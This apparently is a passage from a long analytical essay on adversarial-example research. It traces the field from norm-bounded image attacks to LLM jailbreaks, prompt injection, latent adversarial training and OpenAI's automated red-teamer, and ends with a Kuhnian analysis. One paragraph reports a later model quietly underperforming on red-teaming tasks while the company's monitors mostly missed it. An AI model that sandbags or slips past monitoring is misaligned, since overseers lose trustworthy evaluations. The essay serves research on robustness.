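Researchers can use Olsson's distinction to defend the norm ball without naming an attacker, as Goodfellow did by comparing it to the fruit fly. The distinction also changes how they should judge results. If the purpose is to understand why networks fail, the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain useful features matters much more than another point of robust accuracy without an explanation.

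### A wider meaning of "adversarial example"

Some safety researchers kept the idea of searching for failures but dropped the limit on how far an input may change. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is about a model that performs well in training but would behave unacceptably on some input in use. That input need not resemble anything in the training data. Ordinary adversarial training has to produce the actual input, which may be impossible if the trigger is, for example, next year's news. Relaxed adversarial training is meant to avoid this requirement.

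Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, tried the wider idea. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short stories and built a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt, using injury as a stand-in for catastrophe. They counted any text describing an injury that the classifier let through as an adversarial example, whether or not it was close to another text.

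Contractors looked for such texts, some of them using a tool that suggested replacement words. After the classifier had trained on several thousand examples, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a new one, up from 13. On ordinary stories, the estimated failure rate went from 0.003% to 0.002%, a difference well within the uncertainty. Redwood later said its first account had been too positive given the weak results.

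The table compares this project, and the training of a system under an overseer, with the standard rules.

| | Standard rules | Redwood's classifier | Overseer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what searches for failures | An attacker | Contractors | The main system's training |
| Permitted inputs | Pictures in the ball around a given one | Any continuation of a story | Anything the main system can produce |
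| Failure | A wrong label | An injury that gets through | A high score for a bad output |
| Source of the right answer | The original picture's label | People who read the text | People, where they can judge |

The last row shows that safety researchers gave up automatic labels. Redwood had no original label to copy, so people had to read and judge the attacks, and the classifier trained on far fewer attacks than an image network does.

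The two meanings also confused people. One reader, who was used to adversarial examples being small changes, spent a couple of hours on Redwood's paper and related posts and had to keep remembering that the project meant something else. Someone replied that the term had never been so specific, which has some support, since OpenAI's 2017 post defined an adversarial example as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Redwood's usage was closer to that definition than most of the machine-learning literature was. But a result about one kind of adversarial example may tell us nothing about the other, and the shared name makes that easy to miss.

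### How much of safety research was it?

Alex Ray, an AI researcher, recalled rooms full of posters about variations on epsilon-ball attacks and training. Nearly all of them claimed to help with AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, and in Ray's view "basically all of them were basically wrong". Ray thought adversarial training mainly fixes mistakes the developers can already see, which makes a model more capable but leaves the hidden problems in place. Ray added that defences against one kind of attack often fail against another, as Tramèr and Boneh had found for attacks bounded by different norms.

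Ray's notes were informal, named no papers and gave no count. The verdict is also too sweeping about robustness, because adversarially trained networks do withstand heavy random noise. It is more convincing about alignment, where the posters would have needed some argument linking small changes in images to a system's goals. Ray still thought that adversarial training had a place among many other methods, and that training against a wide enough range of attacks might eventually make a model very robust.

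As late as 2025, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* observed that people often equate the safety of machine-learning systems with robustness to input perturbations, and called many of the threat models narrow and artificial.

This work's share of safety research depends on what counts as safety. *How we define AI safety tools*, from ETO, a research observatory at Georgetown University, says there are no widely accepted standards. Toner and Acharya, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defined AI safety as technical research to identify and avoid unintended behaviour by AI systems. Within it, they looked at robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They started with a keyword search of a map that groups papers by citations, and kept eight groups in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

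The largest of the eight groups, with 4,406 of the 15,197 papers (29%), was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The three robustness groups together made up about 40%. The two most cited papers in these three groups were the ones by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues that had started the work on images.

These shares partly reflect how Toner and Acharya searched. They took some of their keywords from DeepMind's description of robustness, which already included adversarial inputs. They left out "distributional shift" because the term is common throughout machine learning, so they probably missed some work on unfamiliar conditions. The map also groups papers by what they cite, so a paper could count towards safety even if its authors had never considered it safety research. Toner and Acharya called the study exploratory.

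A narrower definition of AI safety gives a very different result. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. Its safety category covered advanced AI and misalignment, and most work on reliability and explanation went into a separate category. It found 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, of which 298 (13%) were about adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But the conferences accepted only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, so adversarial robustness can't have accounted for more than a few dozen a year. The study probably put most papers on small perturbations in another category.

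## What changed when adversarial research moved to language models?

Many of the people who attacked and defended image classifiers now work on large language models. Two of the problems they study, jailbreaks and prompt injections, are closely related to adversarial examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

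Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the norm-ball problem was. They first posted the paper in 2025 and revised it for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken many of the image defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

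### Why a forbidden output needs no ball

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label a photograph of a cat as "guacamole". If the attacker may swap the photograph for one of a bowl of guacamole, that label will be correct. The attack therefore only counts if the altered picture still shows a cat. Requiring the altered picture to stay within a norm ball around the original was a simple way to ensure this without having a person check.

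If a developer decides that a chatbot must never give working instructions for building a bomb, those instructions are an unacceptable reply to any prompt. The attacker therefore has no correct answer to preserve or original request to stay close to, and can submit any text.

Write f for the model, y(x) for the true label of a picture x, and H for the set of forbidden replies. The two requirements are

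- for images: f(x′) = y(x) for every x′ in the ball around x;
- for forbidden content: f(x′) is not in H, for every text x′.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call the requirement for image classifiers label invariance and the one for language models output safety. Label invariance depends on an original input x, which determines the correct label and is the centre of the norm ball, whereas output safety is defined without reference to x.

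The norm ball lost its purpose because the objective changed. Switching from images to text would not have been enough. When people use a language model as a classifier, for example to sort reviews into good and bad, the correct label again depends on the input, and the old definition of an attack applies. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines an attack on such a model as a text x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where the distance d usually has to reflect meaning and grammar.

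The requirement that a model never produce forbidden content, whatever the input, is slightly too strong. If a user pastes in a forbidden text and asks the model to repeat it, the reply contains forbidden content but tells the user nothing new. Rando and colleagues call such cases trivial and note that nobody has a general standard for which inputs count as real attacks. A model can also meet the requirement by refusing every request, just as a classifier that labels every digit a 3 is perfectly robust, so researchers need a separate test of whether the model is still useful.

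Dropping the norm bound removes an objection from Gilmer and colleagues, who had asked which attacker would need to keep a change small. That question doesn't arise for a chatbot whose users can type anything. But the bound had also made attacks comparable. Schwinn and colleagues point out that limits on an attacker both describe practical restrictions and make a test informative, since an attacker with no limit can beat any image classifier by substituting another picture.

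### The two problems side by side

Researchers still use many of the older methods. They use gradients to search for attacks, train models on the attacks they find, test open models with full access to the weights, and share benchmarks. The table, which draws on comparisons by Rando and colleagues and by Schwinn and colleagues, shows how the problem changed. The right-hand column describes jailbreak research as of 2025.

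| | Norm-bounded images | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wrong label | Harmful content, which has no formal definition |
| Limit on the attacker | A fixed budget around a given picture | None on the text, and some attackers may retrain the model |
| Search | Gradients reach the pixels, and attacks reliably break undefended models | Text is discrete, and automated attacks often fail |
| Defence | Adversarial training within the budget, or a proof | Training on known attacks, filters, random changes to the input |
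| Measurement | Comparison with the original label | A person or another model judges the reply |
| Reproducibility | Public weights, a standard attack and a leaderboard | Often closed models that change without notice |

The rules have loosened so far that some language model researchers allow attackers to retrain the model. This would make attacks on image classifiers pointless to study, because the attacker could simply train the classifier to give wrong labels. But when developers release a language model's weights, other people can retrain it, and some researchers try to build models that stay safe even then.

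Adversarial inputs became harder to find because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a gradient step can end at a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, sequences of just twenty tokens. There is also no formula for how harmful a reply is, so search programs have to optimize a substitute that is easier to compute. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks typically succeeded well under 100% of the time, even against models with no special defence.

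The lack of a perturbation limit in attacks on language models undermines one of the most useful checks on a defence. Under the 2019 guidelines, researchers were supposed to raise the perturbation budget until the attack succeeded, since failure with a huge budget meant that the attack was broken. An attacker on a language model already has an unlimited budget and may still fail, so failure could mean either that the defence is good or that the attack is bad.

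Defenders lost the prospect of a proof, at least for now. Randomized smoothing and similar methods need a stated set of changes, and they already took a lot of computation for models far smaller than language models. Rando and colleagues conclude that none of the current defences for language models gives a quantifiable level of security. But defenders gained a new way to catch failures, because a language model's reply can show that something went wrong, and a second model can read the reply and block it. An image classifier outputs only a label, such as "guacamole", which contains no such sign. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong experimental results for these filters, whereas detectors of small image perturbations had mostly failed.

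### Who decides whether an attack worked?

The norm ball let researchers reuse the original label for the perturbed input and count errors automatically. Early jailbreak researchers wanted an equally simple test, so they searched the model's replies for certain phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful.

Using a judge introduces errors of its own. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the reply is useless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. According to Rando and colleagues, a defence that filters replies using a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because the two models miss the same things. Human judges don't always do better, since someone who isn't an expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

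The errors can be large. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose a judge designed to avoid false alarms. When they read the replies themselves, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. For comparison, the top entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are often a percentage point or two apart.

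Schwinn and colleagues add that a single score often measures several different things at once. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but certain models do this in ordinary use because their developers never trained them not to. These models would look vulnerable to attack even though they are behaving as usual. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and a forbidden answer the next.

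Results are hard to compare even when researchers test the same idea. Sheshadri and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and a third group all tested adversarial training that perturbs a model's internal values. The third group used 40 requests from one benchmark and that benchmark's own judge. Hu and colleagues used 100 requests from another benchmark and a different judge. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same judge as Hu's group but a different set of attacks. A reader therefore can't combine the three sets of results into a single ranking like the one RobustBench made for image defences.

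With closed models, outsiders may not know what they are testing. Schwinn and colleagues recall that in 2023 researchers found attacks on open models that also worked on commercial ones. Some of the commercial models soon resisted the attacks, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether the models had improved or the companies had added a filter. Testing also takes more compute, because researchers commonly test language models with 7 billion weights or more, while research on image defences mostly used small networks. Schwinn and colleagues therefore doubt that outsiders will re-test language model defences on the scale that exposed flaws in many image defences.

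### Putting a ball inside the model

Some researchers brought the norm ball back by moving it. Before a language model does anything else with a token, it converts the token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so gradients work on them as they do on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the embeddings E(v₁), …, E(vₙ) of a harmful request with

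E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i.

The limit on changes to the embeddings, ε, is 5–10% of the average size of an embedding. In each round of training, ten gradient steps are used to find the changes within this limit that make a harmful reply most likely. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under those changes. This is the min-max scheme of Mądry and colleagues, except that the attack targets one particular bad output.

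Most points in such a ball don't correspond to any word, so no user could type them. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, training a model to resist these artificial perturbations also made it more resistant to attacks written in real text. One automated attack succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained on text attacks and 10% of the time against one trained with their method, which took at least 299 times less computation. Training on the same requests without the perturbations gave no improvement, so the perturbations must have caused the gain.

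They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to text attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what one would expect from only four data points, all of them versions of one small model, so the correlation is not decisive. They also found that models trained this way had partly learned to recognise the style of the training requests instead of their content. This was even more true of the earlier model trained on text attacks, which would refuse to tell a story if the user asked in that style.

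Other researchers put the ball deeper in the network, where they hoped the numbers would represent concepts more than individual words. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into an early part f and a later part g, and looked for the weights θ that give

min over θ of the sum over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

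The formula differs from the image formula only in the position of δ. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations to trigger failures that nobody has yet found an input for, which was also the aim of relaxed adversarial training. They say they aren't worried about an attacker who can tamper with the model's internals.

Casper and colleagues tested ImageNet networks against 18 kinds of attack that were not part of the training. Applying the norm-bounded perturbation to a hidden layer instead of the input improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On Redwood's injury texts, the advantage over perturbing the embeddings was only about 1%. They also questioned what distance means inside a network. Pixel values all have a similar range, but one hidden unit may vary a hundred times as much as another, so the same perturbation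 can be large for one and trivial for the other. They tried rescaling the units and saw no clear difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own epsilon, as well as the embeddings. They tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 model with six kinds of attack. The most successful attack worked 48.8% of the time on the original model, 14.3% after ordinary training to refuse, and 6.8% after training with the perturbations. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and people could still find ways around the perturbation training by hand.

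Hu and colleagues found a much larger gap. They attacked Llama 3 models with four existing methods and a fifth that uses another language model to generate varied, natural-sounding requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 100 harmful tasks and how often each model complied on a separate test for excessive refusal.

| Training | Most successful of four attacks | Generated requests | Any of the five | Compliance |
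|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Ball around embeddings | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Ball in hidden layers | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Generated requests only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Generated requests and perturbed embeddings | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The two ball-trained models looked fairly robust against the first four attacks, but not against the fifth. Hu and colleagues explain that a ball covers only the neighbourhood of each training request, and that people can ask for the same thing in ways that lie far outside it. Their own method, in the last row, generates many different requests and then perturbs the embeddings of each. It does much better, and the row above it shows that the perturbations still contribute a lot. The fifth attack generates its requests in the same way as their training method, which probably makes their result look better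 than it should, but the older methods' failure rates of 88% and 94% are still poor.

Hu and colleagues set the radius of the ball, epsilon, to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps, so that they had one less setting to choose. This wouldn't work for images, because a classifier would have to give every possible picture the same label, and that label can't be right for all of them. Epsilon was part of the research question for images, but here the defender tunes it to get good results on text attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values.

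Some theory supports the method. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a much simplified model that solves linear regression problems, that training with a larger radius in the embedding space tightens a bound on the harm an input attack can do. But the benefit isn't dependable in practice. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of embedding perturbation as a defence against prompt injection. Attacks then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls such balls "only very crude proxies" for rewording a text, and also trains on paraphrases written by a language model.

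### Limiting where an attacker can write

Rando and colleagues also class prompt injection as a problem with an unbounded attacker. The attacker can choose any wording, but someone who controls a web page can't rewrite the user's instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of limit a rule. It describes an OpenAI system that learns to attack other models and may change only one tool result that the target model receives, or a few unimportant files. The system can write anything there, sometimes up to a maximum length. Programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules.

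This limit comes from what a real attacker could reach, as Gilmer and colleagues had wanted. If the attacker replaces an image that the target model needs for its task, the new image must keep the facts the task requires. Gilmer and colleagues would have called that a content-preserving perturbation, and it has no pixel budget.

Automatic tests of success have also returned in some of the training tasks, where the target model must keep a number secret and a program can check whether the number appears in the reply. For requests the model should refuse, Wallace and colleagues still use a scoring guide to rate how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer.

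### Do people still find worse failures than machines?

Automated methods found stronger attacks on image models than people could. Rando and colleagues observed that the reverse was true for language models, where the best attacks often came from human experts, and they kept this observation in the 2026 version of their paper. In late 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* supported it by comparing people with an automated search on 29 shared scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, the people didn't put equal effort into each scenario.

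By July 2026 the statement was no longer true in general. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios that people had attacked in a prompt-injection contest the year before. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

The 2025 study counted a scenario as a human success if any participant succeeded, whereas OpenAI compared average success rates. A crowd can score well on the first measure even if most of its attempts fail, and worst-case security depends on the best attempt. GPT-Red could also test attacks on the target model before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues caution that it isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of whole classes of attack that it misses. Their comparison with people covers prompt injection but not jailbreaks.

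GPT-Red did not solve the search problem that Rando and colleagues had described. It is a language model that proposes attacks and revises them based on the target's responses, much as a person would, rather than following gradients through the target model. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, with about as much computing power as it uses for the comparable stage of training its main products. The attacker and defenders improve in turn, as in adversarial training on images, but there is no counterpart to Mądry and colleagues' evidence that separate searches reach similar loss values.

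OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked that model in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, much less often than against earlier models. This is real progress against a strong attacker and counts against the bleakest reading of Rando and colleagues, although Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved". But GPT-5.6 had been trained on attacks from the same attacker. It also resisted all the human attacks from the contest, apart from one that the grader had misjudged, but people had written those attacks for older models. Neither test shows how the model would fare against experts who set out to break it.

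The complaint about reproducibility has, if anything, become more pressing. GPT-Red is an internal system, so outsiders can't run it on their own defences as they could run AutoAttack on an image classifier. A capable language model used as an automated attacker can also hold back, which PGD could not. In November 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a later OpenAI model had underperformed on safety research tasks, including attacks on other models, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A low success rate may therefore mean that the defence is strong, that the attacker is weak, or that the attacker held back.

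## Was this normal science in Kuhn's sense?

Kuhn defined normal science as research that builds on past achievements which a community accepts, for a time, as its foundation. By his tests, research on attacks within the norm ball came close to normal science. Research on defences fit less well, mainly because nobody knew whether the defender's problem had a solution, and researchers openly disputed whether it was the right problem.

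Philosophers who write about adversarial examples build mostly on thinkers other than Kuhn, such as Nelson Goodman and David Lewis, so the Kuhnian reading here does not come from them. A related precedent is *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), which applies Kuhn to types of machine-learning model. It argues that researchers committed to one type work to extend its scope and precision, as Kuhn's scientists do with a paradigm.

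Kuhn's scheme is itself disputed. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) objects that Kuhn called rival schools in science rare and short-lived without saying how rare or how short-lived, so a defender of the scheme can dismiss any counterexample as immature science. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) reports that historical case studies don't support sharp breaks between normal and revolutionary science, and that both kinds of progress occur at every scale, down to local problem solving. If so, a specialty can fit Kuhn's description only in part.

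### An achievement to imitate

For Kuhn, an achievement becomes a paradigm if it is unprecedented enough to draw people away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. It doesn't have to be complete, and at first it is "largely a promise of success". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such an exemplar gives later researchers new puzzles, ways of solving them, and a standard for judging solutions.

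In the early attacks on image networks, Szegedy and colleagues showed how to pose the problem, and the fast gradient sign method and PGD provided quick ways to solve it. Later researchers changed the norm, the loss or the step size and kept the rest. Kuhn compared a paradigm to a court decision that later courts apply to new cases. Athalye and colleagues extended gradient attacks in much the same way, adapting them to defences that disrupt gradients.

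On the defender's side, the obvious exemplar is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Their min-max formula gave other researchers something to vary, for example by changing the norm or moving the perturbation inside a language model. Their training method was the usual starting point, and their robust accuracy was the score to beat. Borji found it surprising that adversarial training, proposed by the people who first popularised the problem, was still the most effective defence in 2022. This is less surprising on Kuhn's account, since normal science mostly consists of elaborating one early success. But this success was very partial, since even the 2024 record holder mislabelled about a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

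Kuhn's exemplars are also practice problems for students. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes handwritten digits as the classic example for image attacks. Researchers try many methods on them, at least as a test case, because the pictures are small and the task is already well understood. Freiesleben adds that digits are a poor illustration of any security threat. The self-study course that Carlini, Rando and colleagues drew on also taught through exercises, which were based on published defences. This is the kind of training Kuhn had in mind, although one course is weak evidence of how most people entered the specialty.

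### Rules that few people wrote down

A puzzle needs rules that limit both the acceptable solutions and the steps towards them. Kuhn imagined a child who scatters the pieces of a jigsaw on a plain background and produces a more original picture than the one on the box. The child hasn't solved the puzzle, because a solver must use every piece, turn the plain sides down and interlock the pieces without forcing them. Under the standard rules, an attacker who replaces the photograph with another one hasn't solved the problem either, even if the classifier misclassifies the new one. RobustBench also restricts the defender's steps, by excluding classifiers that behave randomly or whose gradients are generally zero.

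Many early papers never stated the rules, as Kuhn would have expected. He thought that scientists pick up their standards from examples and are often little better than laypeople at describing them. He also thought that they start to care about explicit rules when they begin to doubt their paradigm. If he was right, the 2019 guidelines, with their checklist for authors, were partly a sign of such doubt. They came after two rounds of broken defences had shown that researchers didn't agree on what counted as a proper test.

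Outside the specialty, the word "robustness" had no settled meaning. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, found that it was missing from the indexes of three highly influential textbooks and describe research on it as conceptually fragmented. They propose that something is robust if it stays stable, within a stated tolerance, when something else changes over a stated range. The norm-ball problem specifies every part of this definition by requiring that the classifier's label not change at all when the pixel values change by any amount within the ball. Researchers who shared this version could skip the argument over what robustness is. Philosophers are still having that argument, and Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, studies the limits of any reasonable precise definition.

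### Who could expect a solution?

Kuhn made the "assured existence of a solution" a condition for calling something a puzzle. He argued that a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes can't test anyone's skill, because even the most ingenious person will probably fail to complete it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's looser version of the condition, the solver expects a reasonable chance of success that depends mainly on ability.

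Attackers could expect their puzzles to have solutions. Gradient attacks almost always worked on undefended networks, and skilled people broke most of the published defences they tried to break. Under the 2019 guidelines, researchers whose attack failed were supposed to suspect the attack before crediting the defence. This is very close to Kuhn's remark that a failed project in normal science reflects on the scientist and not on nature. Certified robustness is the exception, because there the attacker's puzzle has no solution.

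Defenders had no such assurance. Borji calls human vision the existing proof that a system can be both accurate and robust, but also suggests that existing network architectures may not be capable of it. If so, a solution could exist but be out of reach of the methods most researchers were using. Human vision is also an imperfect proof, because in one experiment altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly. Both Borji and Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discuss this experiment. Borji replies that the changes were visible and the effects small, and that people are still far more robust than networks at recognising objects.

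The 727 invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues identified are a different obstacle. They are like jigsaw pieces from the wrong box, because no amount of skill would make their original labels right. They made up about 7% of the test set for one very good network, so they don't make the whole problem unsolvable. But perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 was probably never possible, and researchers worked for years without knowing this.

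Defenders did follow Kuhn's pattern when their defences failed. They generally blamed the particular defence or the way its inventors had tested it, and kept the rules. Kuhn describes a similar case in which scientists, for much of the eighteenth century, tried to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws and got the wrong answer. Some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, which in Kuhn's view would have defined a new puzzle instead of solving the old one. The others kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it successfully.

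Borji complains that most research on robustness stayed "loyal" to the usual formulation, and proposes that any change to an image that preserves its true class, including rotation and blur, should count as adversarial. Borji says this would make the problem harder, and intends it to force researchers to look for new kinds of model. The broader problem would be a new puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Researchers who kept the old puzzle have made steady improvements since 2018, but nothing like Clairaut's success in 1750, when he reconciled the moon's observed motion with Newton's theory.

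### Must a good puzzle be important?

Kuhn wrote that it is "no criterion of goodness in a puzzle" that its outcome be interesting or important. Pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, often aren't puzzles, because they may have no solution. So the research could still be normal science even if Gilmer and colleagues were right that no real attacker had to follow the standard rules. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophical paper, doesn't rule this out either. It argues that a model can be a source of knowledge without withstanding every possible attacker. This depends on whether an attack is likely where people use the model, and the paper adds that the model's owners can also protect it by keeping attackers away.

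Kuhn warned that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that can't be stated as puzzles using its concepts and instruments. For example, nobody can specify exactly which crops, borders and blurry recordings viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with, so a researcher who needs an exact set of permitted changes will tend to work on something else. Kuhn also thought that normal science seems to progress so fast partly because its practitioners choose problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving.

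*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2018 critique, asks why people put so much work into the problem for such doubtful gains. It speculates that the problem was easy to take up because one short equation defines it and working on it requires no specialist knowledge of an application. It adds that the papers are fun to read because a tiny change makes a network do something absurd, which comforts readers who like to think that people are superior to machines.

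Two academic accounts give similar explanations. Freiesleben writes that most of the work was on images partly because an imperceptible change and a true label are easy to define for them. Freiesleben and Grote observe that a concise problem is easier to publish at a major machine-learning conference than a general theory of robustness, though they mention this only as a possible sociological factor and don't pursue it. None of the three sources draws on interviews with researchers or compares the popularity of different problems. Still, malware research offers some support for the point about specialist knowledge. Biggio and colleagues had an equally short formula in 2013, but using it on PDF files also required knowing which parts of a file an attacker could change.

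A short equation isn't enough to create a specialty, because researchers looking for counterfactual explanations use practically the same one. These explanations tell someone what would have changed an automated decision. In Freiesleben's example, a bank's program rejects a loan application. Telling the applicant that a salary €5,000 higher and one loan fewer would have been enough is an explanation, while getting the loan by falsely claiming to own two more pets is an attack. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and say the difference is in what the changes mean. Freiesleben thinks there are formal differences too, because an attack has to produce a wrong answer, while an explanation only has to produce a different one.

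Kuhn held that scientists who share a formula can belong to different specialties if they learned to apply it on different examples. Here, one group learned on images of pandas and handwritten digits, and the other on loan applications.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

For several years, researchers had no agreed explanation of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that they lie in rare pockets in the space of images, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they result from linearity in the networks. Freiesleben writes that Tanay and Griffin showed in 2016 that linearity was neither necessary nor sufficient. Tanay and Griffin argued instead that a network's decision boundary can be tilted so that it lies very close to the real data, where a small step crosses it. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks exploit features that really do predict the class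 but that people don't notice.

Looking back on this period, Buckner concludes that nearly every intuition researchers had about adversarial examples was wrong. They had expected an attack to work only on the network it was built for, but attacks transferred to other networks. Researchers also thought simple image clean-up, such as removing noise, would solve the problem, but it stopped only some attacks.

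The disagreement later narrowed. Several groups published comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*, and Buckner reports that even the initial sceptics ended up replicating and extending the results. In 2022 Borji saw a consensus emerging around non-robust features, and a year later Freiesleben and Grote called this the dominant interpretation. They support this by citing Buckner and an earlier paper by Freiesleben, so the claim rests on the judgement of people who hold the view rather than on a survey of the field. They also say that this interpretation is not readily usable for designing a defence, because separating the legitimate features from the rest is extremely hard.

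Even if the interpretation is right, it leaves open what the features are. Buckner compares the question to Goodman's "new riddle" of induction. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", which means green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet everyone expects emeralds examined after that date to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. A neural network has no such ancestry and may generalise from patterns that no person would choose.

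Some of these patterns may be real properties of objects that people can't perceive. Others may be artifacts of how the network processes a picture, like a lens flare in a photograph, which reliably indicates where the light is coming from but wasn't in the scene. Buckner suggests checking whether the same patterns turn up in networks of very different design, and whether acting on them changes anything else in the world. Until someone does, a high predictive score doesn't settle which kind a pattern is.

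Kuhn didn't think a community had to agree on how to explain everything it worked with. He pointed to chemists in the early nineteenth century, who all used the combining weights from Dalton's atomic theory while arguing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Researchers could likewise run PGD on each other's networks and compare the results without agreeing on why the attack worked. The lack of an agreed theory is therefore only weak evidence against calling the work normal science, though it probably made defences harder to invent.

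### Arguments over the problem itself

Disagreement about which problems are legitimate is a more serious difficulty for a Kuhnian reading. Kuhn wrote that debates over legitimate methods, problems and standards are frequent before a field has a paradigm, almost non-existent in normal science, and common again just before and during a revolution. The critique by Gilmer and colleagues appeared in 2018, a year after PGD training and two years before RobustBench. Goodfellow, who had helped to set the problem, was a co-author. Over the next four years, Olsson, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Borji also questioned the emphasis on small perturbations, while other researchers went on publishing defences.

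If this was a crisis of the kind that Kuhn expected to precede a revolution, it didn't end as he described. Kuhn's scientists give up a paradigm when a better one solves some of the problems that had defeated the old one. Many robustness researchers moved to language models and took their tools with them, but Rando and colleagues describe the new problems as harder to define and measure than the old problem. The researchers who moved left a well-organised puzzle unsolved and took up work that looks less like normal science.

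The dispute lasted partly because people wanted different things from the research, so they could agree on every detail of a test and still disagree about whether passing it achieved anything. Goodfellow called the norm ball a toy problem for basic research, while Mądry and colleagues wrote of a security guarantee. In Kuhn's account, a scientist's solution succeeds when fellow specialists accept it, and one of the firmest unwritten rules of science forbids appeals to heads of state or the public. A defence meant for security also has to stop an attacker, who has no reason to follow the specialists' rules.

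Kuhn wrote that the founding of specialist journals and societies usually accompanies a science's first paradigm, but not in medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a social need. Research on adversarial examples is partly engineering, so by the same reasoning, a leaderboard and a shared vocabulary are weaker evidence of a paradigm there than they would be in physics.

### Was it a competition, a toy model or a degenerating programme?

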